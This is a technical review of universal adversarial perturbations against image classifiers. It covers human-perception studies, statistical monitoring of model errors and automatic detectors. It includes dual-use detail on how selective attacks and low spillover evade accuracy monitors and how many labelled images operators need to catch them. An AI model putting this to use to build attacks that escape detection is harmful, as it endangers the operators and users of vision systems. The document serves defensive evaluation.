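Researchers usually respond to the weaknesses of single scores by reporting several. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine, because scores can disagree on adversarial images and attackers can optimise against them. Some of the nine, such as NIQE, are computed without the original image. Another, FID, compares collections of images and is unreliable when the collections are small. If an attacker trained a pattern to keep one similarity score high, as with Stealthy-UAP, a good result on that score shows only that the training worked and is not evidence that people can't see the pattern.

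Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes IFAP, a method that shapes adversarial noise to match the frequencies of the image it is added to. The method, published in IEEE Access in December 2025, is accompanied by a measure called Freq_Cossim, which compares the shape of the noise's frequency spectrum with that of the original image. The measure fills a gap, because noise that does not match the surrounding texture tends to look unnatural.

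Applying Freq_Cossim to universal perturbations raises two problems. First, an ordinary cosine similarity between spectra $a$ and $b$, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\|b\|)$, does not change when the noise doubles in strength. If Freq_Cossim takes this form, it must be used with a measure of size. Second, IFAP fits its noise to each image, whereas a universal pattern has one fixed spectrum. The same pattern may blend into a gravel path but stand out against a clear sky. An average over images would hide this variation, so scores for the worst images should be reported separately.

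### How well the scores match viewers

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compared scores from 24 measures with 30,369 human judgements, mostly of altered images. The judges were computer science students at three institutions. The study ran 20 attacks in 23 settings on six image collections. Half were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a network beforehand so that a trigger in the image produces a chosen label. The others altered only the input, usually with a budget of 8.

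Participants each worked under one of three conditions. The last column gives the share of altered images they caught minus the share of clean images they wrongly flagged.

| What viewers could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 |
| Three other clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 |
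| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 |

Liu, Li and colleagues had expected viewers who had no image for comparison to be the easiest to fool, and they took the rise in the share of altered images flagged, from 62.2% to 67.9%, as evidence against this. But those viewers also flagged almost twice as many clean images, and the difference between the two rates shrank, so they were more suspicious of images in general but no better at telling altered ones from clean ones.

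The study included one universal perturbation, used as a backdoor trigger called AdvDoor, which its developers described as imperceptible to humans. Its average PSNR was 28.09 dB, almost exactly that of the plus-or-minus-10 pattern, and its SSIM was 0.864. Liu, Li and colleagues report that 70% to 80% of viewers noticed attacks in AdvDoor's group, which also contained two other noise-like triggers. This is the most direct human evidence here on a universal pattern added to images, and it goes against the developers' claim.

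Viewers also found noise harder to spot in complex photographs and easy to spot against a clean background such as a blue sky or a white wall. An attacker who perturbs a single image can choose a complex one, but a universal perturbation is also added to plain images, and one of those may be enough for a viewer to notice it.

The next table shows how closely five measures' rankings of the attacks matched a ranking by how often viewers flagged them. The figures are Spearman correlations with the signs removed, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

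| Measure | Original alongside | Other clean images | Nothing to compare | Noise-like attacks only, other clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The measures matched viewers' judgments fairly well when viewers had the original beside the altered image, which is unsurprising because the formulas also use the original. They did much worse when viewers judged an image on its own. Restricting the comparison to noise-like attacks, the kind closest to universal perturbations, brought most of the correlations back up to between 0.75 and 0.81. So PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS can give a reasonable first ranking of similar patterns. The maximum norm was useless for this purpose because most of these attacks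 used the same budget, so its value was almost the same for all of them.

Liu, Li and colleagues concluded that a budget of 8 is generally too large to go unnoticed. Other studies suggest that the threshold depends on the attack and the task:

- Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People almost always missed the faintest perturbations but detected those at 4 and 8 with some consistency.
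- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looking at faces did no better than chance at a budget of 4, but identified the perturbed image 88.3% of the time at 16.
- In a separate test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants sorted a mixture of clean and altered images. They identified 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16.

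At a budget of 16, the detection rate was 42% in one study and 88.3% in another. At budgets of 7 and 15, the particular pattern, picture and viewing conditions determine whether people see the perturbation. None of these three studies tested a universal pattern, so their rates may not apply to universal perturbations.

### A finer scale for faint perturbations

Standard quality ratings put every change that viewers cannot see into one category, so they rank stealthy attacks poorly. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) devised a two-step scale that distinguishes between these changes. They applied 12 attacks to 400 photographs, kept the 10,586 altered images that fooled the network and asked 60 people to rate them in a laboratory. Fifteen observers rated each altered image, which was always shown to the right of the original.

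Observers first looked at each pair for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they scored the altered image below 80 according to how much the difference bothered them. A perceptible but not annoying difference scored 60 or more, a slightly annoying one 40 to 60, an annoying one 20 to 40, and a very annoying one below 20.

If they saw nothing, they opened a grey map of the differences between the two images, amplified 5 times, and raised the amplification until something appeared. An image scored 80 if the change appeared at 5 times, 85 at 10 times, 90 at 15 times and 95 at 20 times. It scored 100 if nothing appeared even then, though no image averaged 100. Differences between scores of 80 and above therefore reflect how much amplification a person needs to see the change, and are a poor measure of how noticeable it is without help.

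Liu, Zhou and colleagues divided the scores by 100 and averaged them over observers. As written, their outlier rule discards any score outside the 95% confidence interval for the mean, which with 15 observers spans only about half a standard deviation on each side. If scores followed a normal distribution, this would discard about 60% of them. The average would change little, but it would be based on about six people instead of 15. The reported intervals imply that individual scores for an image typically had a standard deviation of 8 to 18 points, up to almost a whole category.

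They then compared existing measures with these averages using Spearman correlation and Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. No traditional measure reached 0.89 on either. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.879 and 0.885 for PSNR, 0.748 and 0.827 for SSIM, and only 0.292 and 0.657 for the maximum norm. A2SM, a model they trained on the ratings, reached 0.984 and 0.978.

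Most of that gain seems to come from the training data. An existing quality model, AHIQ, scored only about 0.45 with its standard settings, but 0.976 and 0.972 after retraining on the same ratings. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained A2SM on ordinary distortions instead, it scored 0.873 and 0.875, slightly below PSNR. A2SM was tested on new photographs but with the same 12 attacks it was trained on, so the 0.98 may not hold for a new kind of universal pattern. A2SM also needs the clean original, and an attacker can fool it by adding a further perturbation. One with a budget of about 1 raised its scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average.

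The set contained universal attacks from two methods, GAP and GUAP. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show a scored example from GUAP beside one from FGSM, a simple attack computed separately for each image. The FGSM image had a budget of about 10 and a PSNR of 28.35 dB, and observers gave it 0.33, in the "annoying" range. The GUAP image scored 0.58, "slightly annoying", although its lower PSNR of 27.36 dB would suggest worse quality. The example is weak evidence about universal perturbations as a group, because it is a single image and this version of GUAP warps the picture as well as adding a fixed pattern. Most of the images whose changes observers could hardly perceive came from FGSM at its smallest budget and from CW, another attack fitted to each image, so universal attacks supplied at most a minority.

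### What people miss and what a detector misses

A program may detect a pattern that people overlook. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) measures both human and automated detection of four attacks that make a network label cats as dogs. In a survey, 127 people rated clean and altered images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). The researchers also trained a classifier to tell clean from altered images by their frequency content.

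The table gives the share of ratings that were 0 (unaltered) or 1 (only slightly visible). It also gives the detector's AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly visible | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.34% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 62.55% | 0.50 |
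| SimBA | 27.23% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 8.94% | 0.96 |

People found SimBA-DCT's changes the hardest to see, rating its images close to clean ones, yet the detector caught about 47% of them with no false alarms in cross-validation. More than half of respondents called SimBA's changes very much visible, but the detector had trouble catching them. Both people and the detector spotted the Square Attack, so attacks that people can see don't always evade the detector.

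The order of the middle attacks is uncertain, because the AUCs for SimBA and SimBA-DCT each varied by about 0.12 between test rounds. The two columns also describe different images, because Panebianco and colleagues used a budget of about 13 for the survey and about 26 for the detector. The larger budget made the detector's task easier. None of the four attacks is universal, so the detector could not learn a pattern that repeats from image to image. A universal perturbation could therefore be easier for a trained detector to catch than these figures suggest, even if people overlook it.

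### A viewing protocol

Researchers must first choose whether to show viewers the clean original. Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed it because an attacker has it and can use the comparison to reduce visible traces. Someone who checks a dataset against a trusted copy also has it, but an operator watching a camera feed does not. A test of what the operator would notice should therefore show single images, perhaps after a few clean examples from the same camera. The stricter side-by-side test is still useful, since a pattern that passes it will probably pass the single-image test too.

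Whether people see a perturbation can depend on the instructions they receive. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested a faint perturbation at the top of a phone app's screen on 186 people. None of them noticed it unprompted. Once the researchers told them where to look, only 37.1% still could not see it, while about 21.5% had to zoom in or raise the brightness. The first result applies to people who don't expect a perturbation, and the second to people who are looking for one. An evaluator should first ask an open question, such as whether anything looks unusual, and only then ask people to search for a perturbation.

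Viewing time should also match the setting, since a busy operator may only glance at an image, while an investigator may zoom in and study it at length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues allowed five seconds for the first look, and the students in *Hide and Seek* took a median of about four and a half seconds per pair. In *SSTA* (2023), participants had 100 seconds for each image and could zoom in freely. Screen and image size need to stay fixed, because shrinking a photograph can smooth away fine grain.

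Without unaltered control images, a detection rate has no clear meaning. Panebianco and colleagues found that people who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher visibility ratings to all images, including clean ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues could not measure this tendency because every pair in their study contained an altered image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) mixes clean images with altered ones so that participants cannot tell which kind they are looking at. It also includes images with ordinary random noise. Comparing a universal perturbation with random noise of the same size would show whether the perturbation is more noticeable than the noise.

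A failure to find a difference does not prove that none exists. In *When Agents See Differently*, nine people used the app on their own phones and none noticed the perturbation, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 28% at the usual 95% level. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) address this problem by deciding in advance that altered images count as imperceptible only if their average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. Their protocol also screens participants for colour blindness, checks that they understand the task and excludes those who stop paying attention. With 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested met the margin. Those attacks recolour or regenerate parts of an image and are not universal, but the same margin can apply to any perturbation.

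Screening matters most when participants come from online marketplaces. Liu, Li and colleagues ran 200 questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk and got almost random answers. Workers reported a difference about half the time, whether the two images were identical or completely different.

Repeated exposure is the least tested condition and perhaps the most important for universal perturbations. With 20 images per questionnaire and 23 attack settings, a participant in *Hide and Seek* would typically have seen the universal trigger about once at most. The observers in the study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues each rated about 2,650 pairs built from 100 photographs, so they may have seen the same universal pattern dozens of times, but the researchers do not compare early ratings with late ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* never shows a participant the same underlying photograph twice, to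 rule out memory effects. This standard precaution fails for a universal perturbation because the pattern repeats on every photograph, and evaluators need to measure whether viewers come to remember it.

Viewers can also become more suspicious without learning the pattern. In *IAP* (2025), a study of nearly invisible patches, 28 people with a machine learning background compared 20 pairs of images. A few said that both images in a pair were adversarial, which the researchers attributed to suspicion building up over repeated comparisons. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could show one group the same universal pattern on every altered image and another group a different pattern of similar size and texture on each. If detection rises over the session only in the first group, viewers are probably learning the pattern. If it rises equally in both groups, along with false alarms on clean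 images, they are just becoming more suspicious.

Familiarity might instead help the attacker, because an operator who sees the same pattern on every image could come to accept it as the camera's normal grain. The test should therefore include one session in which the pattern is present from the start and another in which it appears partway through. For a camera feed, the test should also use video. A fixed pattern stays in place while the scene moves, like dirt on a lens, so it may be more noticeable in video than in still photographs.

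## Measuring whether the model's errors would be noticed

To notice an attack from a classifier's errors, an operator needs labelled predictions, which are predictions on images whose true class someone has checked. Behavioural stealth can then be measured by how many labelled predictions it takes to distinguish the extra errors from the network's usual ones. The sample sizes in this section are new calculations from figures published by Zhang and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues, on the assumption that images arrive independently of one another.

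### Why the gap hides spillover

Zhang and colleagues use the gap $d_a - d_o$ as an overall score for selectivity, where $d_a$ is the accuracy drop on the attacked classes and $d_o$ is the drop on the others, or spillover. Attacks with very different spillover can have almost the same gap. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a pattern aimed at three of the ten classes had drops of 78.63 and 14.74 points, a gap of 63.89. A pattern aimed at seven classes had about a fifth as much spillover, with drops of 69.24 and 3.13 points, but a similar gap of 66.11.

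An operator who tracks overall accuracy sees neither number directly. If a share $w$ of the images comes from the attacked classes, overall accuracy falls by

$$D = w\,d_a + (1-w)\,d_o.$$

The gap is 33.9 points for one CIFAR-10 pattern and 49.4 points for the other. The second pattern, which also has the smaller spillover, would be easier to notice because it was aimed at 70% of the images.

### A worked example with overall accuracy

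Take the most selective ImageNet result from the previous sections, the attack on three aircraft classes with ResNet152. Accuracy dropped by 78.7 points on aircraft, from 86.0%, and by 16.1 points on the other 997 classes, from 78.3%. If all classes are equally common, $w = 0.003$ and

$$D = 0.003 \times 78.7 + 0.997 \times 16.1 = 0.24 + 16.05 \approx 16.3.$$

Only 0.24 points of the fall come from aircraft. The overall error rate rises from $p_0 = 0.2168$ to $p_1 = 0.3796$.

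Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the attack. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of labelled images for a one-sided test of this kind:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{0.95}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{0.80}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution. With the aircraft figures,

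$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2168 \times 0.7832} + 0.842\sqrt{0.3796 \times 0.6204}}{0.1629}\right)^2 \approx 44.5,$$

so 45 labelled images are enough, or 51 with the correction that NIST recommends for small samples. (A common shortcut, which uses the clean error rate for both square roots, gives 40.)

If the attacker had achieved the same drop on aircraft with no spillover, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.24 points, and the same formula gives about 189,000 images. Those would include some 570 aircraft, of which the network would have misclassified about 525. The estimate is optimistic because the formula treats the clean error rate as known exactly. An operator who measured that rate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would have a standard error of 0.18 points, about three-quarters of the fall in accuracy, and labelling more new images would not reduce it.

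The table shows how quickly the required number grows as spillover shrinks, with the drop on aircraft held at 78.7 points.

| Spillover (points) | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1 | 16.3 | 45 |
| 5 | 5.2 | about 410 |
| 1 | 1.2 | about 7,000 |
| 0 | 0.24 | about 189,000 |

The argument that a single-class attack escapes notice is sound for a perfectly selective attack but weak for the published ones, at least on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues never reduced the spillover to other classes below 12.9 points.

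Operators don't want an alarm for every small fall in accuracy, since lighting, cameras and subjects all change. Detecting the aircraft attack takes about 100 labelled images if the operator tolerates a fall of 5 points, and about 350 if the operator tolerates 10. The attack without spillover would never cause a fall larger than either tolerance.

### Checking again and again

The formula also assumes that the operator tests once, on a number of images fixed in advance. A real monitor runs continuously, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated data. When they ran a standard test set to a 10% false-alarm rate once, it stayed within that rate, but when they recomputed it as data came in, it quickly exceeded the rate.

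Their alternative keeps a running lower bound on the current error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus the chosen tolerance. If the true error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below the chosen limit. This method usually needs more images than a single well-timed test. In one experiment on altered handwritten digits, shifting the digits was the only change that consistently did serious harm to the network's accuracy, although Podkopaev and Ramdas thought it was arguably the least harmful change to the human eye.

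When the data keep changing, the test measures the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect an attack that starts late. Suppose the operator has already collected 10,000 clean labelled predictions and tolerates a 5-point fall. The aircraft attack would then need about 4,400 further labelled images just to pull the running average past the tolerance. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a fresh test at every time step and stopping when any of them raises an alarm. But if each test has a 5% false-alarm limit, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps, so the individual limits have to be much stricter.

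Newer monitors also tend to test an average over all images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the model's average risk over time with a controlled false-alarm rate. Such a monitor could catch spillover to other classes, but it would hardly react if the model started failing on one rare class, unless the operator ran it on each class separately.

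### Monitoring each class

On the attacked class itself, the signal is enormous. The network normally gets 14% of aircraft wrong, and under attack it gets 92.7% wrong. If an operator labels just two aircraft and raises an alarm when both are wrong, the false-alarm rate is $0.14^2$, or 2.0%, and the chance of catching the attack is $0.927^2$, or 86%. (These are exact binomial calculations. NIST advises against the normal approximation when the expected number of errors is below 5.)

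But the operator doesn't know which class to watch. Testing 1,000 classes with a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate for each would produce dozens of false alarms. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.005% per class. Seven labelled images per class are then enough, if six or more errors trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate per class is 0.0046%, and the chance of detection is 91%. These rates assume that each of the three aircraft classes matches the group's average, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the classes separately.

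If a class makes up one image in 1,000, it takes about 7,000 labelled images to get seven from that class. Detecting the attack through overall accuracy would take 189,000 images without spillover, but takes only 45 with the actual spillover. Per-class monitoring is faster here only when spillover drops to about one point. Grouping similar classes reduces the number of labelled images needed, since the three aircraft classes together would supply seven images in about 2,300.

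Weak attacks are harder to find this way. On VGG16, the attack on "space objects" raised the group's error rate from 43.3% to 63.3%. For a class with those rates, the corrected test would need about 137 labelled images of that class, or about 137,000 images from the whole stream. The spillover of 18.5 points would reveal that attack much sooner.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend that when many monitors run at once, they use methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is usually less strict than Bonferroni. It would help little in detecting a perfectly selective attack, because under the standard version a lone finding among 1,000 tests still has to meet the 0.005% threshold. It would help more if spillover damaged many classes.

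Experiments on natural changes in data suggest that per-class monitoring can also work poorly. In *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2021) changed between one and all of the classes in artificial data streams with 5, 10 or 20 classes. Three standard detectors, which monitor the stream as a whole, missed the change when it affected fewer than half the classes. A detector that tracks recall, the accuracy on each class, began to degrade when fewer than 70% of the classes changed and was at its worst below 30%. Their own detector, which learns a compressed description of each class and checks how well new examples fit it, remained sensitive when only one class changed.

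The poor result for recall seems to contradict the calculation for aircraft. A likely reason is that Korycki and Krawczyk changed the smallest classes first, which were up to 300 times rarer than the largest, and nothing in their set-up made recall fall by close to 79 points. They also judged detectors by how well a classifier performed when it relied on the detectors' alarms, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They leave maliciously injected changes to future work. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) finds that detectors based on error rates often raise false alarms, and calls for detectors that can identify the affected class.

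Another approach searches for the subgroup whose performance fell most, instead of testing every class. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use half the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other half to test it, so the search doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop that trigger an alarm. In simulations with 8,000 examples from before the change and 8,000 from after, the method detected the affected subgroup's drop in 56% of trials when the link between inputs and outcomes changed, and in 94% when the inputs changed. The best competing method detected it in 26% and 46%. The minimum subgroup size was 5% of the data, which is small enough to include a single CIFAR-10 class but 50 times the size of a single ImageNet class.

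All of this assumes that someone is monitoring the model's errors. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They also warn that average performance can hide declines for particular groups of patients. If an operator checks accuracy only occasionally and by hand, even an attack with heavy spillover might go unnoticed for months.

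### Monitoring without labels

An operator could detect an attack that pushes images into one sink class by counting the model's predictions, without the work of labeling images and without knowing which class is the sink. In Benz and colleagues' ImageNet tests, about 16% of images from the other classes ended up in the sink class. With 1,000 equally common classes, each should normally account for about 0.1% of predictions. The operator could raise an alarm whenever any class appears three or more times in a batch of 30 predictions. This would catch the attack in about 88% of attacked batches and raise a false alarm in at most about 0.4% of normal ones.

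This works only if the images vary. A camera pointed at a castle will correctly produce the label "castle" 30 times in a row, so the operator would have to count separate scenes or compare the labels with the camera's usual pattern.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues has no chosen sink class, and they don't report which wrong labels it produced. A surplus of predictions for a few labels might appear anyway, because ordinary universal perturbations tend to push images into a few dominant labels. If it doesn't, the operator can look for a class that the model predicts less often than expected. If all misclassified aircraft receive labels outside the aircraft group and no other images receive labels inside it, aircraft labels would fall from about 0.26% of predictions to about 0.02%. By the same sample-size formula, detecting this drop would take about 1,650 unlabelled images for one group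 chosen in advance, or about 6,900 after correcting for 333 groups of three classes.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) presents a general version of this check, a statistical test that compares the predicted labels on new images with those on reference images. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) adapts the idea to data that arrive one at a time. Both methods are meant to detect real changes in how common each class is. They might well raise an alarm during an attack, but an operator could take it to mean that fewer aircraft were flying. Labelling a few of the suspicious images would show which explanation was correct.

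Confidence is a less reliable clue. A simple method estimates accuracy by averaging the network's confidence in its predictions, after adjusting that confidence to match accuracy on known data. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) adjusts each class separately, because networks tend to be underconfident about rare classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends this to performance estimates for each class. Such estimates seem to be what an operator needs against a single-class attack, but the 2022 method chooses the adjustment by the predicted class, so an aircraft misclassified as a castle would get the castle adjustment.

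Benz and colleagues observed that networks put the attacked images into the sink class with high confidence, so an accuracy estimate based on confidence could stay high while the true accuracy collapsed. The attack by Zhang and colleagues may be easier to detect this way, because the cap on its training reward could leave many wrong labels with scores only slightly above the others, but nobody has measured this.

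*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) detects failures by comparing the deployed model with another that does equally well on the training data. If the two disagree strongly on new data, the deployed model is probably failing. For universal perturbations, the second model should come from a different network family. Zhang and colleagues used VGG16 to build a perturbation that targets aircraft, and it lowered ResNet152's accuracy by only 0.67 points on aircraft and 0.02 on other classes. The two networks would therefore start to disagree as soon as VGG16 failed. Perturbations built on ResNet152 did transfer to VGG16, so the two networks might fail together in that case.

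These checks use only the model's outputs. Detectors that inspect the images themselves are a separate line of defence.

### Class frequency, cost and delay: a traffic-sign case

An attack by Benz and colleagues sent 89.0% of "turn right ahead" signs, and 0.2% of all others, into the sink class, "turn left ahead". If the network normally gets 98% of signs right and all 43 classes are equally common, errors into the sink class alone lower overall accuracy by about 2.3 points, and an operator needs about 310 labelled signs to detect the drop. Even an attack this selective is fairly easy to notice when the attacked class makes up one image in 43 and ordinary errors are rare.

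If only one sign in 1,000 is a right-turn sign, the fall in overall accuracy shrinks to 0.29 points, and the number of labelled signs needed to detect it rises to about 15,000. Monitoring each class separately requires four labelled right-turn signs, with an alarm at three errors, but finding those four would require labelling about 4,000 signs.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although confusing right with left may be much more dangerous than confusing two speed limits. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with any bounded loss, so an operator can give dangerous errors more weight. If the network almost never confuses right with left on clean images, two such errors are strong evidence of a problem. A sample of about 3,400 labelled signs would have an 80% chance of containing at least two of these errors.

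The time needed to collect these labels depends on labelling capacity. If a fleet of cars sees 10,000 signs a day and people label a random 100 of them, overall accuracy would reveal the attack on the rare sign after about 150 days. Per-class monitoring would reveal it after about 40 days, by which time the cars would have misread about 350 right-turn signs. A delay in labelling adds directly to both times. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can process labels that arrive late, but it can't detect the attack before they arrive.

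The operator can do much better by choosing images to label according to their predicted class. If left-turn signs are equally rare, about three-quarters of the images that the network labels "turn left ahead" under attack would be something else. Labelling five images from each of the 43 predicted classes, and raising an alarm if any class has three or more errors, would have about an 89% chance of catching the attack. If about 2% of the predictions in each class are normally wrong, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3%. The check takes 215 labels, or just over two days' work.

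## Choosing a detector for universal perturbations

An automatic detector can raise an alarm on the first perturbed image without anyone having to label anything. Four detectors for image classifiers and a related one for text, published between 2017 and 2023, show the main ways to detect perturbations automatically. They differ most in what the defender must have beforehand, such as example patterns or access to the network's inner layers.

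Some papers report only a detector's accuracy on a test set in which half the images are perturbed, which hides the false-alarm rate. If the detector flags a share $D$ of the perturbed images and a share $F$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2},$$

so the miss rate, $1-D$, and the false-alarm rate add up to twice the error rate. A detector with 98% accuracy could have a false-alarm rate anywhere between 0 and 4%. On a camera feed of 10,000 clean images a day, that is the difference between no false alarms and 400.

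### Examining what a cleaning network removes

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built the first defence specifically for universal perturbations. It starts with a "rectifier", a small neural network that outputs a cleaned version of an image at the same size. The defender places the rectifier in front of the classifier and trains it on clean and perturbed images, leaving the classifier unchanged. The training aims for the classifier to give the rectifier's output the same label as the original clean image. These labels come from the classifier, so no person has to supply them.

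The detector works on the difference between the image before and after the rectifier cleans it. The subject of the photograph mostly cancels out, leaving what the rectifier removed. The detector converts this difference to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, then uses the strengths of these waves to predict whether the image was perturbed. The system classifies the cleaned image if the detector flags a perturbation, and the original otherwise.

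The rectifier has to train on many different patterns, or it may learn to remove only a few. Computing real patterns was slow, and Akhtar and colleagues considered more than about 100 infeasible. For each network, they computed 25 patterns with a maximum norm of 10 and 25 with a Euclidean norm of 2,000. They used 20 from each set for training and added synthetic patterns until they had 250.

The procedure for making a synthetic pattern of the first kind starts from a blank pattern and repeatedly adds a step of random length in the direction of a randomly chosen real pattern. It stops when the maximum norm reaches the budget, and keeps the result if its Euclidean norm is at least the average for real patterns. This relies on the earlier finding that patterns which fool a network tend to share directions. The synthetic patterns fooled the networks less often than the real ones, but adding them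 made training faster and improved the rectifier.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 new images, after adding one of five new patterns to about half of them. They had checked that no two real patterns of the same kind were closely alike, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising near-copies. The table gives its accuracy on three networks.

| Network | Euclidean patterns, trained on the same kind | Maximum-norm patterns, trained on the same kind | Euclidean patterns, trained on the other kind | Maximum-norm patterns, trained on the other kind |
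|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 81.3% |
| CaffeNet | 98.1% | 97.8% | 84.2% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 98.6% | 92.5% | 98.1% |

At 98.5% accuracy, the false-alarm and miss rates add up to 3%. At 81.3% they add up to 37%, which would make the detector useless on most camera feeds. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the low figure to the size of GoogLeNet's maximum-norm patterns, whose Euclidean norm averaged about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the other networks. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector had trained on patterns with a norm of only 2,000 and was 94.6% accurate on new ones of that kind. It probably learned something about the texture of its training patterns that didn't carry over to the maximum-norm patterns.

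The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of up to 97.5%, compares the classifier's accuracy under the full defence, on a test set with about half the images perturbed, with its accuracy when every image is clean. It is not a detection rate. Because the classifier would do well on the clean half without any defence, the undefended network would still have scored about 61% on this measure, based on the paper's other figures for the same test. The defence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the perturbations.

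A defence trained for one network can partly protect another. With maximum-norm patterns, CaffeNet and VGG-F kept 89% to 94% of their clean accuracy when each used the other's defence. They kept only about 74% with GoogLeNet's defence, compared with 57% to 60% with no defence. A defender who can't compute patterns on the deployed model should therefore compute them on a closely related network.

The rectifier takes a lot of computation because it processes the image at full resolution through five blocks of two layers each. With the usual filters of 3 by 3 pixels, it needs about 19 billion multiplications for a 224 by 224 image, while ResNet50 needs only about 4 billion to classify the same image. But a false alarm does little harm, because the system still outputs a label. Akhtar and colleagues found that cleaning an image unnecessarily reduced accuracy by 1% to 2% at most. They also recommend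 keeping the rectifier secret, since an attacker who has it could attack the rectifier and the classifier together.

### Matching the image against known patterns

If the defender knows roughly what the pattern looks like, statistical theory gives the best possible test. *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Goel and Moulin, 2020) applies this theory to patterns that push images into a chosen sink class.

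Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of clean images, a function that is high for images likely to occur and low for unlikely ones. If an attacker has added the pattern $\delta$ to produce $x$, the original image was $x-\delta$. The density of $x$ under attack is therefore $p(x-\delta)$. According to a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more attacks than one that raises an alarm when the ratio $p(x-\delta)/p(x)$ exceeds a threshold. For a small pattern, a first-order approximation of the logarithm gives

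$$\ln\frac{p(x-\delta)}{p(x)} \approx -\,\delta^\top \nabla \ln p(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ln p(x)$, called the score function, gives how quickly the image becomes more probable as each pixel value rises. The expression multiplies the score by the pattern, value by value, and sums the results. The total is large when removing the pattern would make the image more like an ordinary photograph.

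The defender doesn't know which sink class the attacker has chosen. Goel and Moulin therefore average the known patterns for each sink class $t$ into one pattern $\bar\delta_t$, compute the match for each class and keep the largest:

$$T(x) = \max_t \left(-\,\bar\delta_t^\top \nabla \ln p(x)\right).$$

The detector raises an alarm if $T(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets to give an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean images. The averaging may be a weakness, because if the patterns for a sink class varied widely, they would partly cancel and the average would match none of them well.

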